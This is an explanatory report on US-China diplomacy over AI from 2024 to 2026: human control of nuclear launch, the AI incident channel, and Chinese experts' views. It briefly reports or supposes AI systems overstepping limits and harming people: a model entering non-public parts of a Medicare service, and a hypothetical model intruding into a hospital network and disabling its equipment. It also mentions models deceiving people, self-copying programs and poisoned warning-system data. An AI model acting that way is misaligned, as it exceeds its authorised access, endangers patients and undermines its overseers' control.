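| Options for the leader | Draft and rank possible responses | No | Yes |
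| Decision | Choose whether to fire | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | Authenticate the order and pass it to the crews | Unclear | Yes, as part of executing the decision |

Suppose a satellite detects bright flashes of sunlight over an enemy's missile fields. One AI model classifies them as 30 missiles, and another rates the attack as almost certainly real. A third gives the leader three options, all of which involve firing within six minutes, and the leader picks the top one. The government could say that it had kept to the Lima sentence because a human made the decision.

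Something close to this happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm instead of an attack. Petrov assessed warnings and had no power to launch missiles, so the Lima sentence would have allowed his government to replace him with software.

The assessment step matters so much because even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If a real attack comes on one night in a million, the system will raise about 100 false alarms for every genuine one, so any single alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. A leader who knew only that the system was right on 99.99% of nights might well believe the alarm.

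These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for an AI system because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, makes this point about scarce data. It also warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations because these look more objective than human judgment. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored certain threats.

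The options an AI system suggests could also be a problem. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) points out that in war games, AI models of the time tended to suggest using nuclear weapons. A leader could reject such advice, but might have only a few minutes to think of an alternative.

"Human control" could reasonably be read to require more than a human's approval. On this broader reading, a leader controls a decision only if they understand the information behind it and have a real chance to refuse, so the sentence would also restrict the use of AI in the earlier steps. Neither government has committed itself to this interpretation. RSIS lists the definitions of human control and oversight among the questions that governments still have to answer.

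The sentence is also unclear about decisions that people make in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which The Washington Times describes as able to launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A human would have decided to switch such a system on, perhaps months earlier, but no human would control the moment of launch. Most people would probably say that this violated the spirit of the sentence, but a government that wanted such a system could argue that it didn't break the Lima understanding.

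The other steps in the chain come under the presidents' separate call for "prudent and responsible" military AI. That standard is so loose that neither side could show the other had broken it. Beijing also left it out of its formal readout. The two governments did not define AI, agree on inspections or set a penalty for a breach. The Lima understanding is therefore a shared declaration, the least demanding kind of agreement.

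### Earlier and broader pledges

The United States had already promised more than this, both alone and with allies. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in adopting the wider formula in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Three weeks before Lima, Biden published a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that he also reaffirmed that a human should always be "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, which would cover Petrov's job as well as the president's.

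Britain and France describe their version as long-standing policy. All three governments kept some discretion by using the word "critical", since each can decide which actions are critical. The wording also allows AI to assist with warning and assessment as long as people stay in control and involved.

Members of the US Congress tried to put the principle into law before Biden took it to Xi. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House of Representatives introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, but Congress put a weaker provision into the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. It declares as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including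 the requirement that a person act before the president's order is carried out. The provision covers the transmission step, which the Lima sentence leaves unclear, but it carries no penalty.

### A first step, a restatement or a model

Biden's officials presented the Lima understanding as a foundation for further work on AI safety and nuclear risk. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) considers it helpful because it reduced fears that major powers might automate launch decisions, and perhaps more important because it showed that they could agree on the subject. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls it the most significant advance in talks with otherwise modest results. The Center for AI Policy welcomed it but warned that it was not binding and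 that a formal agreement might never follow.

A more sceptical view is that both presidents merely described what their governments were already doing. The wording supports this, because "maintain" and the Chinese verb 维持 both imply that the control already exists. Chhabra had called the principle "long-stated U.S. policy", and Sullivan admitted that there was no imminent risk. The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces and would be unlikely to hand control of its most destructive weapons to a machine.

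But the sceptical view does not explain why China held out for most of 2024. If Beijing had seen no disadvantage in the sentence, it could have accepted it in Geneva. Its refusal suggests that it did see one, perhaps only that agreeing would let Washington open a conversation about Chinese nuclear weapons. The Washington Times had also reported in June that nobody knew how China would use AI in nuclear command, and the Lima statement at least showed what China's leader was willing to say about it.

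Xi had little motive to promise human control while planning the opposite, because a leader who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give up personal power and risk a catastrophic accident. This makes his statement more credible than most nonbinding statements, but less useful as evidence about whether China would accept limits it did not already want.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, accept most of the sceptics' facts but draw a more encouraging conclusion. In their account, each country kept humans in charge because it thought this was a good idea for its own reasons, not because the other had promised to do so. The two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest this kind of parallel commitment as a possible model for other understandings on AI.

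This description fits the evidence best, although it may understate how much China's position moved during 2024. The understanding is a limited model for other agreements because parallel commitments work for things that both governments would avoid anyway, and machine control of a launch is probably the easiest case. A military that expects AI to give it faster or more accurate warning of an attack has no such reason to hold back.

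### What has happened since

When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the understanding, he answered, "No, obviously not." Trump's administration has not publicly repudiated the understanding, but it voted against a broader version at the United Nations, which is the clearest evidence so far of its attitude.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in Lima and urges other countries to make similar declarations. It then goes much further, demanding human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system and urging the nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice.

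The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against, and China abstained. According to RSIS, the three Western governments objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Evidently the nuclear powers want to keep the option of using AI in the steps the Lima sentence does not cover. If so, the sentence was probably narrow because neither the United States nor China would have accepted a wider one.

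The American vote may also reflect a general dislike of UN rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. That objection would not apply to a promise between Washington and Beijing.

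Diplomats tried again at the NPT review conference in New York in the spring of 2026. Proposals for human control of nuclear command systems at first had unusually broad support, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, but that the final draft left it out. If that is right, China did not object to the language, which is a small sign that it could accept something broader than the Lima sentence. The conference failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

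Trump and Xi had an opportunity to renew the understanding when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chatham House suggested beforehand that they reaffirm it and perhaps extend it to cover how AI errors could escalate a crisis. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* quotes Trump as saying that he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation. Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

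The results of Xi's visit to Washington in September also did not include human control of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and, separately, a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. It also lists an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, so Beijing did publicly commit to the channel. As in Lima, this second Chinese document included more than the formal readout of the presidents' talks, which had left out the channel.

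Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the principle to every step of a nuclear launch. However, "involved" is weaker than "control", and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen records no such agreement.

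## Official US-China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

Most public exchanges on AI between the United States and China have been between their presidents. Before the Shenzhen summit, officials had met specifically to discuss AI only twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The New York meeting led to the two governments' most practical agreement on AI so far, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but neither has said publicly who would answer it.

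### Geneva and the gap that followed

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials held the first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Both worked on technology full time, while Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, dealt with the United States on every subject, from Taiwan to fentanyl, as head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation included officials from other Chinese bodies, among them the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner.

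The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI and had asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

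It would be unfair to blame Yang for this, because the Foreign Ministry normally runs official talks with the United States, and an engineer in his place would probably have brought the same instructions about export controls. But a diplomat who covers a whole continent cannot say much about how Chinese companies test their models, the kind of information Chhabra and Center would have wanted.

When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments were still discussing a second round of AI talks. Biden's officials did not hold it in the eight months they had left after the Geneva meeting, although the Fudan researchers connect its failure with Trump's return to office. Trump's team then spent much of 2025 on tariffs. When Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea, that October, he named AI as a possible area of cooperation, in a list that also included telecoms fraud and infectious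 diseases.

### Beijing in May and New York in September

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". In Liu's description, Washington advertised deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine of "constructive strategic stability". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), is consistent with this, as it opens by presenting the visit as good for "businesses and consumers".

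The clearest statement on AI came from Beijing four days after Trump left, when Xinhua reported that the Foreign Ministry had confirmed the presidents' agreement to hold talks between their governments. Lim and Kok (2026) write more cautiously in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the presidents discussed an official dialogue in May but did not formalise it. Both accounts could be right, since an agreement to talk need not specify a date, an agenda or participants.

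By July the two governments were planning to meet in September. Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States, but that the two sides had yet to settle the dates, the other participants and the agenda (summarised in Quartz, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected them to aim modestly and try to agree on basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Neither government has published a shared definition since.

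When asked on 7 September about the planned talks, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in contact on AI, 邵 and 冯 (2026) report in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another) and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok write, but did not cancel the talks. It had called off the arms-control meeting of July 2024, so it may have wanted the AI talks more.

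Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the world's top two AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He also said that the two sides had established an AI dialogue, which might meet again in about two months.

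Xinhua's account mentioned discussion of issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics and left out the proposal. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports. The New York talks were the first only if Geneva, where the Foreign Ministry was in charge, is excluded. The talks seem to have restarted under a different ministry, at least on the Chinese side.

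Both sides now sent economic policymakers, which removed the mismatch seen in Geneva. They were also far more senior. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, several levels above Yang, and he and Bessent could settle in a weekend matters that two department heads would have had to refer to their superiors. But none of the three principals works mainly on AI, and they were negotiating tariffs in the same talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussion within "consultations on economic and trade issues". A dispute over soybeans could therefore delay discussion of runaway AI, and a negotiator might be tempted to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on the other.

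### The White House, 24 September

Xi and Trump met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had published no readout by the following morning, so the fullest early record of what Trump said about AI in private came from the Chinese Foreign Ministry. According to the ministry, Xi said that in AI the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more", and that they should not guard against each other. By its account, Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and strengthen cooperation.

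Trump had sounded quite different that morning, when he posted on Truth Social that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". At the arrival ceremony, Xi said that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, though "jointly" overstates their agreement, since Trump had just ruled out changing anything.

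The summit at first seemed to have produced no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Late on 25 September, however, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing confirmed both the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

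*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the published US and Chinese texts side by side. They are nearly identical, so officials must have negotiated the wording. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both include a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. However, the Americans wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese wrote "in November 2026". The Americans also called the subject "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese kept "AI".

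The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026). Beijing's own text suggests that it either did not agree to the change or agreed and then did not adopt it. The dispute over the name is harmless as long as Washington uses "SI" to mean AI in general. If American officials later took "SI incident" to mean only incidents involving the most advanced systems, the two governments would have different understandings of what their channel covers.

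On 28 September, a foreign reporter told Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun that China had long wanted broad, multilateral rules, while the United States preferred something limited to safety and alerts. The reporter said the new arrangement matched the American preference and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo did not dispute the description. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that he repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through their dialogue, so Beijing apparently sees no conflict between the UN process and the bilateral one.

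On 23 October, a month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi still wanted the two countries to go beyond exchanging views. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI.

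### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent described the American agenda in most detail on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The quotations are from *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story.

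Testing before release was a new topic that neither government had mentioned in the September texts. Sharing "best practices" would mean telling each other how to test, without either side promising to do it. This could still be useful, since the United States would probably be safer if Chinese laboratories also used a good American method for checking whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. However, Bessent was describing the agenda he expected, and Beijing had not publicly endorsed it.

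The same speech shows that the two governments had got much further on trade than on AI. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent reported a consensus on identifying lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a Chinese promise to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans over two years. He said the AI dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen but gave no comparable figure or deadline for it.

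Xi and Trump met there on 19 November. The only mention of AI in Xinhua's English readout is Xi's general sentence about safety risks and human control. The readout does not mention the incident channel, model testing or military uses. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the military agreement he attributed to the two presidents was one of the trip's main achievements.

AsiaOne reports that he described the agreement in at least two ways. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second would cover only the launch of a major operation, and it is hard to think of a government that would launch one without any human involvement. Voice of America (2026), in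 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent may have been interpreting Xi's general sentence, since AI that always remains under human control would presumably remain so in a war. Or Xi may have said something about the military that Beijing left out of its readout. After the Lima meeting, the Foreign Ministry published the fuller text a day late, so an omission from the first readout is weak evidence that Xi didn't say it. Until Beijing confirms the military agreement, the only source for it is one American official who was speaking from memory on television.

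| Summit in 2026 | What the American side reported on AI | What the Chinese side reported on AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A fact sheet that opens with benefits for business | An agreement to hold talks between the governments | Beijing made more of the AI talks |
| Washington, September | An "SI" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel | The name of the technology |
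| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Coordination on AI safety risks; AI always under human control | Only Washington reported a military agreement |

It is also unclear whether the round due in November took place as a separate meeting. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have taken its place. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

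### Trump on guardrails and on China's position

The phrase "joint guardrails" in the table is Trump's. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed that joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). On the same trip, he told the APEC leaders that he opposed AI regulation, whether "robust" or "globalist".

He had been saying similar things for months. Early in September he called fears about AI a hoax. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that existing law, enforced by the Department of Justice, was enough. He has also argued that slowing down American companies would help China catch up.

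Neither a telephone line to Beijing nor an exchange of testing methods gives anyone authority over American companies, so Trump could call both of them guardrails without contradicting what he told the UN. His post of 24 September is harder to reconcile with Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposal of a guardrail four days earlier, because leaving AI "exactly where it is" would mean adding none. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent. Bessent's conduct is probably a better guide to future American policy than Trump's wording, as long as Trump doesn't overrule him.

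In the same post, Trump claimed that leaving AI alone "is China's position also". He was partly right. Beijing has refused American calls to slow development, and Lim and Kok note that it objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. China's conduct supports the claim if Trump meant that neither government wanted a cap on what its companies build.

China wants rules on AI, so Trump was wrong if he meant that it shared his opposition to them. Xi contradicted him within hours by asking for human control, and Guo and Wang both later called for global governance of AI, which Trump had rejected at the UN. China also regulates AI at home. The two positions therefore overlap mainly in that neither government will let the other slow it down. Both could still accept the dialogue and the channel, because neither would slow them down.

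### How the incident channel would work

OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal exercise in June 2026. If an American model instead got into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in western China, and began disabling its equipment, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to the United States without being able to tell whether it was an accident, a crime or an American attack.

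A warning would have to pass through five steps to arrive in time, the first of which is detecting the problem. The company running the model would probably notice it before the American government did, so the channel depends on the company reporting it quickly. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing from the plan.

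An American official then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If the threshold is low, the two governments would send each other dozens of messages about minor faults and officials would stop paying attention to them, but if it is high, the first message might arrive after the hospital had lost power. The type of incident also matters. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. The models were American and the hackers may have been Chinese, so it is unclear which government should have warned the other, or whether the channel should cover crimes committed by people at all.

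The next step is deciding who should be told about an incident. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but neither a finance ministry nor a vice premier's office is the natural place to take an overnight call about hospital computers. The recipient has to be available at any hour, understand the technology and be able to reach the people who might otherwise order retaliation.

The message would ideally identify the model, describe what it was doing, say whether it was still running and state that nobody had ordered the intrusion. These details would help the Chinese, but by sharing them the Americans would be admitting a fault and revealing what the model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. But that may not be enough for the recipient to check the story, and a government that had attacked the hospital on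 purpose could send exactly the same message, so the warning would need some supporting evidence to be credible.

In the last step, the Chinese would respond, at a minimum by acknowledging the message, looking for the intruder and holding off on retaliation while they searched. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes reports both his argument and Chan's.

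| Step | What the governments have said | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing specific | Whether companies must report incidents, and how fast |
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents, or those that affect national security, in Bessent's words | Which incidents qualify, and whether attacks by people count |
| Contact point | The channel will be direct | Which office staffs it on each side, and at what hours |
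| Message | Warnings should be prompt, according to Bessent | What a message must contain, and how the recipient could check it |
| Response | Nothing specific | Whether the recipient must reply, investigate or hold back |

On 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism", a term that suggests each side would be expected to notify the other. Six days later, both governments announced a "communication channel", which either could choose not to use. Beijing has publicly accepted the channel but not any particular way of running it, and neither government has publicly promised to send a warning.

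### Unanswered calls

Chinese officials have sometimes not answered earlier emergency lines with the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said it was an accident. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, even though the two presidents had opened a direct line the year before, and that President Jiang Zemin would not speak to Bill Clinton for several days. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to find someone who would talk to them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

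The equipment worked in all three cases. In 1999 and 2001, Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had decided what to say, and in 2023 they refused the call as a protest. A new line for AI would not change either behavior. Harjani thinks both countries could easily set up the notification mechanism but doubts they would use it effectively.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the mechanism does not require the two sides to trust each other first, because it "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities". He thinks named contact points, an agreed way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is the main danger.

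Past military calls offer some support for this. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took the call, and he had reason to, since China was the side that felt threatened and Milley could tell him what the United States intended.

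Sun's argument is therefore strongest for an AI incident that threatens both countries at once, such as a program that copies itself across networks worldwide. Both governments would then want information, and either would hurt itself by refusing to talk. The argument is weaker for the hospital in Chengdu, which is much more like Belgrade. One country has suffered the damage and may be too angry to answer when the other calls to say that it was a mistake. Agreed contact points would help with confusion in the first hours, but they would not help if a leader had decided not to answer.

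Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to be talking regularly before the first AI crisis. They could start with little effort by holding regular test calls about invented incidents. The calls would require each side to name an office and keep it staffed, and a Chinese official who had spoken to the same American every month might find it easier to answer a call about a real incident.

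## What Chinese scholars and scientists say about working with the United States

Government officials would run the incident channel, but most people who understand advanced AI work for companies and universities. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). China's experts have been much blunter than its government about how AI could go wrong, and many want to work with the United States to prevent it. They disagree about how much the two countries could do together, and even those most in favor of cooperation have doubts about American motives.

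### Scientists who warn of extinction

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the UN Security Council in July 2023, at the meeting where Ambassador Zhang Jun made his remark about a runaway horse. Zeng went much further than the ambassador, saying that AI could drive humanity extinct and that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as MIRI quotes him. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. On this view, AI could wipe out humanity without hating people if it competed with them for resources and had no reason to leave them a share.

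Zeng has also signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. That view is a strong reason to slow AI development, which the Chinese government has refused to do.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls him one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later, he warned that sufficiently intelligent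 models would deceive people.

Yao proposes a largely technical remedy. At the 2026 conference, he called for open methods, shared standards and tests that other researchers can repeat, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Repeatable tests would suit two countries that distrust each other, because an American laboratory could run a Chinese test itself instead of having to trust the reported result.

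Xue Lan, a policy scholar, heads that institute at Tsinghua. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Yao and others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". On the panel with Sanders, he complained that the world's many regional and bilateral AI agreements were too fragmented to work as well as they should, which is an argument for connecting a US-China deal to wider rules.

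### Xiao Qian on trust

MIRI quotes Xiao Qian as arguing in April 2025 for trust and cooperation between the United States and China to "address the existential risks of AI". The quotation is accurate, but most of her article, *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025), explains why the two countries do not trust each other. She breaks trust down into credibility, predictability and reliability. Mutual suspicion has made credibility "impossible to achieve", she writes, and Trump's return has made predictability scarce. AI adds a reliability problem because it makes things up and its makers cannot fully see how it works. So even if the two governments trusted each other's intentions, neither could be sure what the other's AI systems would do.

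In 2025 she proposed that each government define the sensitive areas in which it would not cooperate, and not keep enlarging them. Outside those areas, they could compare safety policies and good practice, and slowly build trust. At the time, she thought restoring a basic level of trust was "the only way out".

By 2026 Xiao was proposing more modest cooperation. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she wrote that China and the United States might find it hard to become partners in AI, but that both had a responsibility not to cause a disaster together. In September she proposed starting with keeping powerful AI from criminals and terrorists, which both governments want. The two governments could list the kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack they consider unacceptable and the kinds of infrastructure that need protection. A joint working group could compare ways of testing models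 before release.

Xiao still thinks official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and she suggests that neither side impose new sanctions just before a meeting. Five days after her article appeared, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of malicious distillation. The talks went ahead, so they apparently needed less mutual confidence than she thought.

### Scholars who want managed competition

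A larger group of policy scholars accept the rivalry as a given and look for ways to keep it from causing a disaster. The presidents' meeting in May 2026 prompted many to write. Sun Chenghao of CISS, who has also defended the incident notification mechanism, wants to build on the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he suggests that Britain, France and Russia adopt it, and that China and the United States consider extending it to other strategic weapons. He also suggests that the two countries study the launch process step by step to identify where AI is dangerous and agree on red lines there.

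Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks AI may bring benefits there. This is close to China's official position, since Beijing abstained when the UN General Assembly voted for human control of the whole command system. He also says nuclear secrecy and the difficulty of verification would make deeper military cooperation hard, so he expects more progress on civilian matters.

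Qi Haotian is more pessimistic about military AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of CISS essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), he writes that neither country is likely to give up a military advantage in AI, and that both could "win the race but lose security". He describes how this might happen with nuclear weapons. AI makes hidden missiles easier to find, so the weaker side fears losing its missiles in a first strike and, in a crisis, may fire them while it still can. The promise of human control would not prevent this, because a human would make the decision to fire.

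Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues in the same collection that the United States concentrates on making its best models more powerful, while China wants to spread AI through its factories and public services. If he is right, a cap on the most powerful models would interfere with American plans more than with Chinese ones. But Lu is describing government strategy, and Chinese companies may have different goals. Xiao notes that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, both Chinese companies, have recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

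Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods if the two countries do so as equals. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into an assessment system designed by the United States alone. She wants the talks to cover only high-risk subjects, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting ordinary AI products and scientific exchange. She also says developing countries must have a say. The condition of equality could cause trouble in practice, because American institutes have more experience testing advanced models, and China might see an American method as an imposition even if it were simply better.

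Cai's colleagues at Fudan University wrote about the May summit both before and after it. Beforehand, they divided American strategists into three groups: hawks who would talk only while tightening export controls, moderates who want to manage shared risks, and realists who see calm relations as a chance for each side to build up its strength. They thought political divisions in Washington and its hard line on China could limit what any talks achieved.

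Afterwards, three research assistants at the university looked to chip sales, rather than talk of guardrails, for evidence of American sincerity. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether both sides mean what they say. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. But the American government wanted a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering.

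China may therefore have delayed buying H200s partly because it objected to the terms, not only because it feared depending on American technology. If so, the delay is weaker evidence that China is committed to self-reliance.

### Why many Chinese experts distrust the United States

The most common suspicion is that Washington uses safety as a pretext to slow China down. Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, told People's Daily that the American government sees leadership in AI as essential to its global power. Li argued that blocking trade and research is hard to justify, so some Americans portray Chinese AI as a threat. Xiao is much friendlier to cooperation, but she too writes that China sees American export controls as an attempt to deprive it of its right to development.

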